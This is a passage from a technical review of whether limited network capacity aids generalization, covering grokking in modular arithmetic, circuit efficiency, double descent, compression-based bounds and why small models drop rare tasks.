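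They averaged their results over ten runs with different starting weights and data, and networks this close to their limit sometimes switched between total failure and perfect success from one run to another. Barron and White report only one result for each size and setting, which is a weakness because they chose their key network for being close to its limit. The rerun with different regularization reduces this concern somewhat, because the smallest network succeeded there too.

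The bracket experiments also qualify what Barron and White found about learning two tasks together. At depths left out of training, networks that learned both bracket tasks averaged 62.7% accuracy on the first task, while networks that learned only that task averaged 98.5%. The runs varied widely. When networks wrote out their steps, the averages were 98.6% for those that learned both tasks and 98.8% for those that learned only the first. Learning a second task therefore doesn't have to ruin performance on the first, even in a network of fixed and modest size, if the training examples show how to reach the answer.

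### Evidence in favor of smaller networks

Some experiments favor the smaller network. In *Intertwining Generalization and Memorization*, Coxe-Conklin and Smith (2022) compared networks of different sizes on a linguistic task and found that all of them developed ways of generalizing. They suggest that the smaller ones may arrive at a narrower range of strategies that work better on new data. This is a more careful version of the argument, in which size affects the kind of rule a network finds and large networks do more than memorize. The published abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

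*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a more striking case, a network that solves puzzles by applying the same two layers repeatedly to improve its answer. With 7 million parameters, it solved about 45% of the first set of ARC puzzles, which require working out from a few examples how colored grids change, and about 8% of the harder second set. It outscored several large language models of the time on both sets. That comparison provides little evidence about capacity, because only the small network was trained specifically on puzzles.

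The comparison with a larger version of the same network is more useful. Both versions were trained on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and shuffled copies of them. The two-layer version solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, while a four-layer version with twice as many parameters solved 79.5%. The larger version repeated its layers fewer times, so the two did a similar amount of computing. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted but offers no theory of why. The result fits the argument from limited capacity reasonably well. It also shows that a network with few parameters can still do a lot of computing, which probably matters for any rule that takes many steps to apply.

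### How small is too small

The number of parameters a network needs to have room for a rule varies with the task. In Barron and White's experiment, about 1,500 were enough for single-digit arithmetic, but about 2,100 were too few when the network also had to store the 50 capitals. In Valle and Reid's experiments, the number needed depended on the length of the bracket strings.

It is less clear when a network becomes too large. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks of varying capacity to invent a code for passing descriptions to each other. They expected a middle range of capacity in which the code would be compositional, meaning that it reuses parts in new combinations, as sentences reuse words. Networks that were too small failed, as expected, but the researchers found no point at which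 extra capacity did harm, and they left the question open.

Barron and White's arithmetic and Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku puzzles are the strongest signs here of an upper limit on network size, and both involve very little training data. For arithmetic, the useful range of sizes was also narrow. The network just large enough to learn the task solved the withheld problems, but one less than four times as large did not, and none of the four sizes did when the capitals were added to the training data. To use this effect deliberately, a developer would have to match the network's size closely to one task. A language model has to learn many tasks of different difficulty, which compete for the same parameters, so a size that is just right for one will be too small for others.

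## Grokking: which is learned first, the examples or the rule

Some networks that answer every training example correctly but fail on new ones later learn to answer the new ones too, if training continues on the same examples. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*. It matters to the argument from limited capacity because these networks have ample capacity to memorize their training examples, and do so first, but still go on to learn the rule.

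### The discovery

Most research on grokking uses modular arithmetic, which works like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Arithmetic mod 97 counts from 0 to 96 and then returns to 0. It also has division, where a/b means the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Mod 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. When the modulus is prime, every division except by 0 has exactly one answer.

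Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer on half of the division table mod 97 and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes between 11 and 13. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Accuracy on the other half barely moved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

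The network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. The 4,656 answers it trained on contain about 31,000 bits of information. Even at half a bit per parameter, the lowest of the capacity estimates, the network could have stored more than six times that amount. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain why it learned to divide.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. With large training sets, accuracy on the training examples and on the rest of the table rose almost together. With smaller ones, the networks fitted their training examples about as quickly but took far longer to generalize. One table Power and colleagues used gave the results of combining reorderings of five objects. When the training set covered 25 to 30% of this table, cutting the set by 1% lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

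On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y mod 97, the networks never generalized within the time allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the entries.

### The rule inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table mod 113, then examined its weights and internal signals.

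The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, turns through the angle for the first number and then the angle for the second, and reads off where it has landed. It does this at several *frequencies*, which set how far around the circle one unit goes. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/113. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly this form:

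score for c = sum over the frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would barely distinguish the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 1, for example, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead improved performance slightly.

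Division has a similar rule. For a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of a single base number, so multiplying means adding exponents and dividing means subtracting them. Mod 7 with base 3, the number 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so dividing 3 by 5 gives 3⁻⁴. The powers of 3 repeat every six, so this equals 3², which is 2, as before. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication reduce it to addition in this way.

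Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, so they could track how the network learned it. At many points in training, they removed the five frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on its own training examples. The more it relied on the rule rather than memory, the more its performance should drop. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), the network memorized the examples and didn't use the rule. From epoch 1,400 to about 9,400, it relied increasingly on the rule but still did poorly on new sums. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only after that, up to epoch 14,000, while it was losing what it had memorized.

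The sudden jump is therefore misleading. The network had been learning the rule for thousands of epochs, but the examples it had memorized apparently still interfered with its answers to new sums.

### Why the rule replaces the stored examples

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network that already answers every training example correctly goes on to change its method. Their explanation relies on weight decay, which they write as a penalty added to the prediction loss:

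total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network gets all the training answers right, it can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident in them, but this usually takes larger weights, which increase the penalty. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever internal mechanism, or *circuit*, gives the most confidence for the least weight. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit more efficient.

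A circuit that stores examples needs larger weights as it adds more of them. A circuit that applies the rule already gets new examples right, so the weights it needs stay the same size. With very few examples, storing them takes smaller weights than applying the rule. Beyond some critical data size, the rule takes smaller weights, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than the examples. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues found that test loss fell immediately when the two were equally fast to learn, and never fell when the rule needed larger weights than storage.

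They tested the idea on addition mod 113. They isolated memorization by training networks on random answers, and isolated the rule by training other networks on large parts of the addition table and checking that nearly all of the output came from the rotation method. For a given level of confidence, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the size of the weights needed by the networks that used the rule stayed the same.

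Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict something nobody had reported. A network that has learned the rule should go back to memorizing if it is trained further on too small a part of the table. They observed this and called it *ungrokking*. Below a certain amount of data, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though all the later training examples were correct sums that the rule could already answer. As they also predicted, the drop came at almost the same amount of data whatever the strength of the weight decay.

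Near the critical size, the two circuits can end up about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the table's 12,769 entries, and at least six clearly settled at generalizing only partially. One of them reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

The account's main weakness is that networks can also grok without weight decay, as the division network of Power and colleagues did. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that ordinary training also tends towards efficient circuits, but more weakly. They expect language models to behave less neatly, since these combine many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they form. Another paper titled *Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version of the account, in which the network's internal structure simplifies and compresses as it moves from memorizing to generalizing.

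Either account can explain why a network would learn the rule even when it has room to memorize the examples. Circuit efficiency may also explain why larger networks sometimes fail to learn it. The 196 problems in Barron and White's test of single-digit arithmetic may have been too few to make learning the rule more efficient than memorizing the answers, though nobody has checked this.

### A race between two processes

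Varma and colleagues compared memorizing and generalizing mainly by how large the weights must be for each. Song and Ye compared how quickly each is learned, in transformers of many sizes. They used the division tables modulo the ten primes from 97 to 139, trained on half of each table, and repeated each combination of prime and network size ten times.

They timed memorization and generalization separately. To time memorization, they gave each network random examples with random answers, containing as many bits as the training half of the division table, and counted the epochs until it got 99% of them right. To time generalization, they trained the network on the training half of the division table and counted the epochs until it got 99% of the held-back half right.

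The smallest networks did badly on both halves of the division table. Somewhat larger ones generalized immediately, doing well on the held-back half as soon as they had learned the training half. Even larger ones showed grokking. Song and Ye counted a size as consistently grokking only if all ten runs reached 99% on the training half before reaching 98% on the held-back half.

Half of the division table for the prime 113 contains 6,328 examples. The networks choose each answer from 115 symbols (the 113 numbers and two signs), so a random answer holds about 6.85 bits, and 6,328 of them hold about 43,300 bits. These networks can store 0.785 bits per parameter, so they need about 55,000 parameters to store them all.

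The smallest networks that learned the task at this prime had slightly fewer parameters than that. They had too little room to store the answers, so they must have found something more compact, as the argument from limited capacity says. But Song and Ye found that networks with capacity well above the size of the data still generalized at once, although the argument implies that networks should switch to memorizing once the answers fit. At prime 107, for example, a network with about 137,000 parameters had room for 2.8 times its training data, and at least one of its ten runs showed no delay.

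Song and Ye's explanation is that a network with only moderate spare capacity memorizes very slowly. They fitted a formula to their measurements:

memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

Here f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. They fitted another formula to generalization time, which falls roughly in proportion as the number of parameters rises. For prime 113, the two formulas give these times:

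| Parameters | Share of capacity filled (f) | Epochs to memorize random answers | Epochs to generalize on division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.5 | about 3,100 | about 240 |
| 220,000 | 0.25 | about 190 | about 110 |
| 550,000 | 0.1 | about 37 | about 40 |

From the first row to the last, generalization becomes six times faster and memorization more than eighty times faster. The network with 110,000 parameters has twice the capacity it needs to memorize the examples, but it would learn the rule long before it could finish memorizing them. In the network with 550,000 parameters, learning the rule and memorizing the examples take about equally long.

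Song and Ye suggest that memorization slows down in a fuller network because examples share parameters. Correcting one stored answer disturbs others, which then need correcting again. The less spare capacity the network has, the more of each improvement is lost to these repairs. A simplified mathematical model of the process gives an exponential formula of the right kind, but they have not confirmed its assumptions for real networks.

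### How far to trust the timings

The formula for memorization is least reliable near the top of its range. For a network with about 114,000 parameters, it gives about 2,700 epochs, but two runs that Song and Ye let continue for longer took 10,416 and 11,724. The original fit had excluded the slowest runs, those that had not finished within 5,000 epochs. In a slightly smaller network, with room for about 1.8 times the data, neither of two runs had memorized the random answers after 30,000 epochs.

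However, Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on, which lowers it, and accuracy on the held-back half with dropout off. They report that memorization appears two to fourteen times faster with dropout off, with the largest difference in narrow networks. This would close much of the gap in the table's first row, though probably not all of it, given how long the extended runs took. It also means that in some cases of "immediate" generalization, there may have been a short delay after memorization.

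Most of the delays near the threshold are short. At prime 113, in networks with about 138,000 to 155,000 parameters, the shortest delay among the ten runs was two or three epochs. One recorded run with about 554,000 parameters reached 99% on the training half at epoch 55 and on the other half at epoch 95. Both delays are far shorter than the thousandfold delay in the original discovery. "Grokking" here means any delay that appears in every run.

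Even so, comparing memorization time with generalization time predicts fairly well the network size at which delays begin. For each prime, Song and Ye found the size at which the two times were equal. Across the ten primes, these sizes came in almost the same order as the sizes at which consistent grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988). But grokking consistently began at a smaller size than predicted, typically about 32% smaller. This gap changed with the training settings and the task, so anyone using the method elsewhere would have to recalibrate it. When Song and Ye changed the number of layers, they had too few usable cases to judge the predictions.

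The formulas also imply that consistent grokking should disappear for large enough tables. A larger prime means more data to memorize. Adding parameters speeds up memorization only to a point, because even a network with far more capacity than the data requires needs several epochs to memorize it, whereas the predicted generalization time keeps falling. Using a second, steeper fit for memorization, Song and Ye calculated that for primes above about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193), generalization would be faster than memorization at every network size.

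Song and Ye then tested larger primes. Consistent grokking became rarer, but it still appeared at five combinations of prime and network size beyond the predicted limit, with primes 173, 181 and 191. It did not appear at any size they tried for primes 193, 197 and 199, though at one size for 197, eight of the ten runs still had a delay of an epoch or two. When they reduced the training share for 197 from half the table to 40% or less, consistent grokking returned.

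In these results, small networks have an advantage within a limited range, because they can find a rule before they have had time to memorize the examples. That advantage probably doesn't extend to safety training. The set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples considered earlier would fill only about 0.15% of the capacity of a model with 1 billion parameters. At that level, according to the formula, a model ten times larger would memorize the set less than 2% faster. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small, initially untrained networks to which Song and Ye fitted the formula.

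### Memorization speed in other models

Song and Ye point out that their result agrees with earlier work by Tirumala and colleagues, who found that larger language models memorize faster. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) found a very large difference in *diffusion models*, which generate data by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The researchers trained these models on 20,000 different strings, produced by a fixed set of grammar-like rules that allowed about 6.4 billion in total. This let them tell whether a model was following the rules to make new strings or copying ones from its training data.

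Models of every size learned the rules first and began to copy training examples later, the reverse of the order in grokking. Within 4,000 epochs, more than 95% of the strings generated by the widest model, with 4,096 channels in each layer, were copies. The narrowest, with 256 channels, had barely reached 10% after 100,000 epochs. The narrowest model therefore spent much longer generating valid new strings without copying.

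This is a practical advantage of a small model for someone deciding when to stop training. However, before the models copied whole strings, they went through a phase of overusing the most common patterns in the training data, and this phase lasted longer in smaller models. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues saw the same difference between face-generating models with 63 million and 109 million parameters. A small model can thus seem safely free of copying while its output is already becoming less varied. The researchers leave open whether language models that predict the next token behave the same way.

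### What a delay implies about the finished network

A delay in generalizing shows that a network learned the training examples before it could handle new ones, but it doesn't mean the finished network is worse. In experiments by Power and colleagues, final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training-set sizes, although the time needed to reach it varied enormously. A large network that memorized first can eventually learn as good a rule as a smaller one that generalized at once.

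The result of comparing two networks therefore depends heavily on when researchers compare them. After 10,000 steps, the division network of Power and colleagues would have looked like a pure memorizer, and a smaller network that had already generalized would have seemed permanently better. But longer training does not always remove such a difference. It did not help Barron and White's largest arithmetic network.

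A network that will later generalize and one that never will can both have perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, so accuracy may not distinguish them. The measurements by Nanda and colleagues can, but only because the researchers already knew which rule to look for. A network that generalizes immediately may still have memorized particular examples. Song and Ye note that memorization probably happens at the same time as generalization, and their measure of generalization time does not separate the two.

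The order of learning is also a poor predictor of whether a rule will last. The networks in the ungrokking experiments had learned addition perfectly before further training began, and whether they kept the rule depended on how much of the addition table that training covered.

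## Why large models generalize although they have room to memorize

Large image-recognition networks usually do well on new pictures, even though experiments show that they can memorize their entire training sets. If having room to memorize led networks to memorize, they should do badly. This is the main objection to the argument from limited capacity, and it also rests on theories of why such networks mostly learn general patterns.

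### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They trained each network once with the correct labels and once with random labels, which a network can get right only by memorizing them.

One network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures, whether their labels were correct or random. On test pictures, it scored 86% after training on the correct labels and 10%, the level of guessing, after training on the random ones. The 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits, so the network could store at least that much. It could have memorized the correct labels one by one too, but it learned something that also worked on new pictures.

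Regularization does not explain the difference. The network scored 86% without weight decay or random cropping, and adding both raised that only to 89%. On ImageNet, a harder set with 1,000 classes, another network's test accuracy fell from 78% to 60% when Zhang and colleagues turned off all regularization. That is a large drop, but 60% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Given these results, the classical formula sets no meaningful limit on the error, because a network that can fit any labeling of 50,000 pictures can express at least 10^50,000 rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that guarantees based only on a network's design are usually too weak.

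Training must be able to reach complicated rules but tend towards simpler ones when those fit the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could reach only simple rules, the network would have failed to fit the random labels.

### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found signs of this tendency early in training. They trained a network 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. With real pictures, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When random noise replaced the pictures, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance. If the network had stored each picture separately, all of them should have been about equally hard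 to learn, so it was probably using patterns that fit some pictures better than others.

They also trained networks on data with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. Accuracy on pictures kept out of training peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had learned the general pattern before they learned the noise.

One reason large models generalize is that examples sharing a pattern shift the weights in a similar direction, while only a single example pushes the weights toward a given random label. As infinitefaculty explains, this makes shared structure faster to learn than a collection of separate facts. In grokking, the network memorizes the examples before it learns the rule, because the examples are quicker to learn. Whether a network first learns the pattern or memorizes the examples depends on how easy the pattern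 is as well as on the size of the network.

Arpit and colleagues also found that when they replaced some pictures of handwritten digits with noise, networks had to be larger to reach their best accuracy on real digits. They suggest that a larger network can store the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the digits. This is the opposite of what we would expect if limited capacity made networks generalize. However, they found no relationship between capacity and accuracy when they put random labels on CIFAR-10 pictures.

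### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The traditional view includes only the first fall and the rise, which it attributes to overfitting. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger models. They used 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits to train a simple network that computes fixed features from each picture and learns only how to weight them. Test error peaked when there were as many features as training pictures, and at that point the network could not predict new digits at all. With still more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum.

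At the peak, the model has just enough weights to fit every training example, so almost no other combination of weights would fit them all. With more weights, many combinations fit, and training can find one in which the weights are small. Small weights make the model's output change more smoothly as its input changes.

For example, suppose a model must output 1, and its only feature has the value 0.1. The feature's weight must then be 10. If the feature is off by 0.02 in a new case, the output is off by 0.2. Now suppose the model has 100 features, each with the value 0.1. A weight of 0.1 on each gives the right output, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If each feature has an independent error of about 0.02, the errors largely cancel out, and the output is off by only about 0.02.

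Belkin and colleagues drew two curves through the same ten points, using one model with 40 features and another with 4,000. The larger model's curve was smoother, and the overall size of its weights, on a comparable scale, was 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model.

The same thing happens in more realistic networks. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) reports that test error peaks as the layers of a common image network widen, with 15% of the CIFAR-10 labels deliberately made wrong. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* describes the effect in a transformer trained to translate. According to OpenAI's *deep double descent*, changing the number of training examples or the amount of label noise moves the peak. A model that was past the peak can therefore get worse with more data, if the added data moves the peak close to the model's size.

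*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that regularization, including stopping training early, may be the reason. Another likely reason is that no model is nearly large enough to fit all its pre-training data. In fine-tuning, by contrast, both small and large models are probably well past the size at which test error peaks.

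### Why counting parameters misleads

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a model should be able to express complicated rules but be biased toward simple ones. He calls this a *soft inductive bias*. As an example, he fits a curve using powers of x up to x¹⁵, with a penalty that grows with the power. The penalty leads to a straight line when the points lie on one, but the higher powers are still available when they don't. In his tests, this curve matched or beat both a curve limited to x² and an unpenalized one with all 15 powers, whatever the amount of data and the complexity of the true pattern.

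An old result in learning theory makes the idea exact. It replaces the number of rules that a network could express with the length of the description of the rule it has learned. Leaving out a small correction, it gives:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((0.69 × C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here C is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a code chosen before seeing the data, n is the number of examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the size of the network.

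If a network trained on 50,000 examples can be described in 5,000 bits, then with 95% probability its error on new cases is at most 19 percentage points above its training error. If the description takes 166,000 bits, the margin exceeds 100 points and the guarantee is worthless. A network that has fitted 50,000 random labels needs about that many bits, because random labels cannot be compressed. A network with the same number of parameters that has learned a real pattern may need far fewer. Wilson cites a guarantee of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

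He also argues that larger networks tend to find solutions with shorter descriptions. When a parameter can change slightly without making the predictions much worse, it can be written with fewer digits. Larger networks have many more solutions of this kind, so training is more likely to find one. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) supports this with a measure of how many independent aspects of a network's weights the data determine. Among networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, this measure, calculated from the training data alone, closely tracked performance on new data.

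*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) used a different measure, which separates the complexity a network uses on training examples from the complexity it uses on test examples. As networks grew past the size needed to fit their training data, the complexity used on training examples kept rising while the complexity used on test examples fell. We would expect this if large networks store oddities in a way that has little effect on new cases.

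The theory is incomplete. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models tend more strongly toward compressible solutions. infinitefaculty points to a recent generalization guarantee based on compression that still favors models with fewer parameters, although larger ones generalize better in practice.

### A guarantee for language models

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, developed a guarantee for language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of computing, so the best training set size grows in proportion to the model. The guarantee is an upper limit on the test loss of a slightly simplified copy of the model, equal to the training loss plus four terms.

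Two of the terms come from the simplification. Rounding each parameter to a few bits shortens the copy's description but worsens its predictions, and the *quantization gap* is the resulting increase in loss. The copy also gives every token a small minimum probability so that no single mistake can make the loss infinite, which adds a *smoothing cost*. The other two terms depend on the model's description length per training token, which is 0.15 bits at 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter.

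The table shows the sizes in a typical example, in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Term added to the training loss | Size in the example | As model and data grow together |
|---|---|---|
| Description length per token × loss from random guessing | 1.2 | constant if bits per parameter are fixed |
| Variation in loss between tokens × square root of description length per token | 0.03 | falls |
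| Smoothing cost | 0.5 | constant if bits per parameter are fixed |
| Quantization gap | 0.1 | falls |

The total is about 1.8 nats, loose for a model with a training loss of about 2 but far better than the 11 nats of random guessing. Finzi and colleagues calculated the terms for the Pythia models, an openly available family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest model because rounding damaged it too much. The guarantee improved with model size, but only the small terms shrank.

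They then estimated description length with a prequential code, which measures how much a model learned during training instead of counting its parameters. The estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, would hold only about ten times as much information, or a tenth as much per training token. With this estimate, the largest term also falls. For the models tested, the estimate gave a weaker guarantee than counting parameters, but the researchers expect it to give a stronger one starting somewhere around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

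The guarantee covers only new next tokens in contexts the model trained on, not entirely new documents. It also compares larger models trained on more data with smaller models trained on less. If two models train on the same text, the version of the guarantee based on parameter count allows a bigger gap between training and test loss for the larger one. The larger model may still have the lower test loss, because it fits the general pattern better.

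### Why rare cases require memorization

So far, large models seem able to memorize without much harm. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorization can be necessary for accuracy. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) summarizes his argument that many data sets have a long tail of examples with features that occur only once, and that a network has to memorize these examples to predict them correctly.

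Suppose a learner has to name the animals in photographs. Half the photographs show common species, and the other half are spread evenly over 10,000 rare ones. In a training set of 20,000 photographs, each rare species appears once on average, and about 3,700 of them appear exactly once. These 3,700 species account for about 18% of new photographs. No general rule gives their names, so the learner will get nearly all of that 18% wrong unless it memorizes the single examples. Memorizing them gives it a chance of recognizing each species when it appears again.

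The learner usually can't tell in advance whether an unusual example belongs to a rare species or is mislabeled. Memorizing all the unusual examples works well if the mislabeled ones affect only photographs that closely resemble them. Memorization and accuracy on new cases can then rise together, and a learner with too little capacity would lose the rare cases first.

### Language models recall more and predict better as they grow

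Larger language models do recite more of their training text, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues established in 2023. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) recounts that finding and also compares models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters in a controlled experiment. Von Arx and Dieudonné trained both sizes from scratch on about 103 billion tokens, mostly web text, and added book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times.

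In the recall test, each model received 100 tokens from an excerpt and produced the next 32, which were scored by their overlap with the original. The larger model's text overlapped more. Overlap was used because the smaller model produced too few exact matches for a stable comparison.

The larger model also did better on most other tests. Among models trained in the ordinary way, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 53.2% on easy science questions and from 32.4% to 36.4% on choosing sensible endings for short passages. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 26.2 to 25.3 on Wikipedia text. On several harder tests, both sizes scored close to chance, so those scores are of little use for comparing them.

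But Von Arx and Dieudonné also trained models to fill in missing passages from the text on either side, and these models had slightly worse perplexity on Wikipedia text at the larger size. The comparison covers just two sizes. Still, it shows that a model can recite more of its training text and also do better on other tasks, as we would expect from Feldman's argument.

### When a capacity limit could still help

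Limiting capacity is most likely to help when there is little training data. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that in modular addition, smaller training sets were more likely to produce double descent, in which larger networks do worse over a range of sizes. Wrong labels can extend the problem to even larger networks. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* found that when label noise is high enough relative to the number of examples, test loss eventually rises again after the second descent, so networks of intermediate width do best.

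Many passes through the same data also increase the risk of memorization. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained image-generating diffusion models with between 3 million and 201 million parameters on small sets of CIFAR-10 pictures. Memorization is a more serious problem for these models, because one that has fully memorized its training set generates only copies. As with the models that generated strings, the larger ones began memorizing sooner. But they also reached better image quality than the smaller ones before that point, so stopping training in time worked better than using a smaller model. The time before memorization began grew in proportion to the number of training pictures.

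Regularization can also partly substitute for a capacity limit. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout greatly slowed the memorization of random labels with little or no loss of accuracy on real pictures. A small network might therefore beat a large one when neither is regularized, but lose to it when both are.

Safety training often meets the first two conditions, since its data sets are small and developers may train on them several times. But choosing a small language model would probably not impose the limit, since even a small one has more than enough room to memorize the data. A developer worried about memorization could instead stop training earlier, use dropout or train only a very small adapter, and could do any of these with a large model.

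## What small language models fail to learn from mixed data

Most of the small networks described so far learned only one or two tasks. A language model learns a vast number at once during pre-training, all with the same parameters. Some tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, come up in nearly every sentence, while others may come up once in millions of words. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks a small model fails to learn in these conditions, and why.

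They start from a formula that fits the losses of language models of many sizes:

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that no model could remove. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. More text shrinks only the last term. If α is 0.46, as one published estimate has it, cutting the parameters to a tenth makes the middle term 2.9 times as large, however much text the model trains on. This suggests that a small model never learns some part of the data. The argument assumes the formula holds for unlimited text, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. The formula also doesn't show which part is missing, so they turned to a network simple enough to analyze exactly.

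### Which patterns a small network keeps

This network learns many tasks, each appearing at a fixed frequency. The right answers in a task depend on several *features*, which are combinations of the input numbers. One feature might account for 60% of the variance in the answers (a measure of how much they differ), and another for 10%. The network's shared first layer outputs only N numbers, where N is its width, so it has room for N features. A separate output layer for each task then computes the answer.

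Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest error fills its slots in order of *utility*:

utility of a feature = frequency of its task × share of that task's variance that the feature explains

A network of width N keeps only the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a network of width three has to learn a common task with three features and a rare task with two.

| Feature | Frequency of its task | Share of the task's variance | Utility | Kept with three slots |
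|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first feature | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | yes |
| Common task, second feature | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | yes |
| Common task, third feature | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | yes |
| Rare task, first feature | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | no |
| Rare task, second feature | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | no |

The network learns the common task perfectly but none of the rare task, even though the rare task needs only two slots and the network would learn it perfectly if trained on it alone. The total error, which is the sum of the dropped utilities, is 0.10. Giving the third slot to the main feature of the rare task would raise it to 0.11, so training favors the last refinement of the common task over most of the rare one.

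A fourth slot would go to the rare task, and the third would too if that task were slightly more frequent. At a frequency of 12%, its main feature would have a utility of 0.096, compared with 0.088 for the common task's weakest feature.

A small network can also fail to learn a task because the task is complicated. If the rare task's variance were spread evenly over eight features, each would have a utility of only 0.0125, and the network would need many more slots before it learned much of the task.

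Huang and colleagues checked the rule by training networks of many widths on 32 tasks of unequal frequency. The error on each task closely matched the prediction. When the tasks in further runs also differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted what the networks learned, but utility still did. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 made no difference. The error on tasks that did not fit stayed close to that of a network that always gives the average answer.

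The exact rule applies only to this simple linear network. A language model has no fixed number of slots, and nobody can list all its tasks. The general idea is more likely to apply to language models, since training rewards a model for reducing its average error, and a rare pattern contributes little to that average.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking rule describes the best final network but not how training reaches it. A rare task may appear only once in hundreds of steps, so the network must retain some of what it learns from each appearance until the next. Huang and colleagues found that small networks have trouble doing this because of *interference*, in which updates for one task disturb what the network has learned about another.

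The simplest case has a single slot and two unrelated tasks with one feature each. The slot points almost entirely at the common task's feature, and then a rare example tilts it slightly towards the other feature. Each later update for the common task removes part of the tilt:

share of the tilt left after G common updates ≈ (1 − 2η)^G

Here η is the size of a training step. If η is 0.01 and the next rare example comes after 10 common updates, 82% of the tilt remains. After 100 common updates, only 13% remains, and the network has to start almost from the beginning.

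A network with more slots can learn the common tasks well enough that their updates nearly stop. These updates come only from errors that the network still makes on the common tasks, and Huang and colleagues prove a limit on their size:

size of the common-task update ≤ 2 × √(highest common-task utility × unexplained part of the common tasks)

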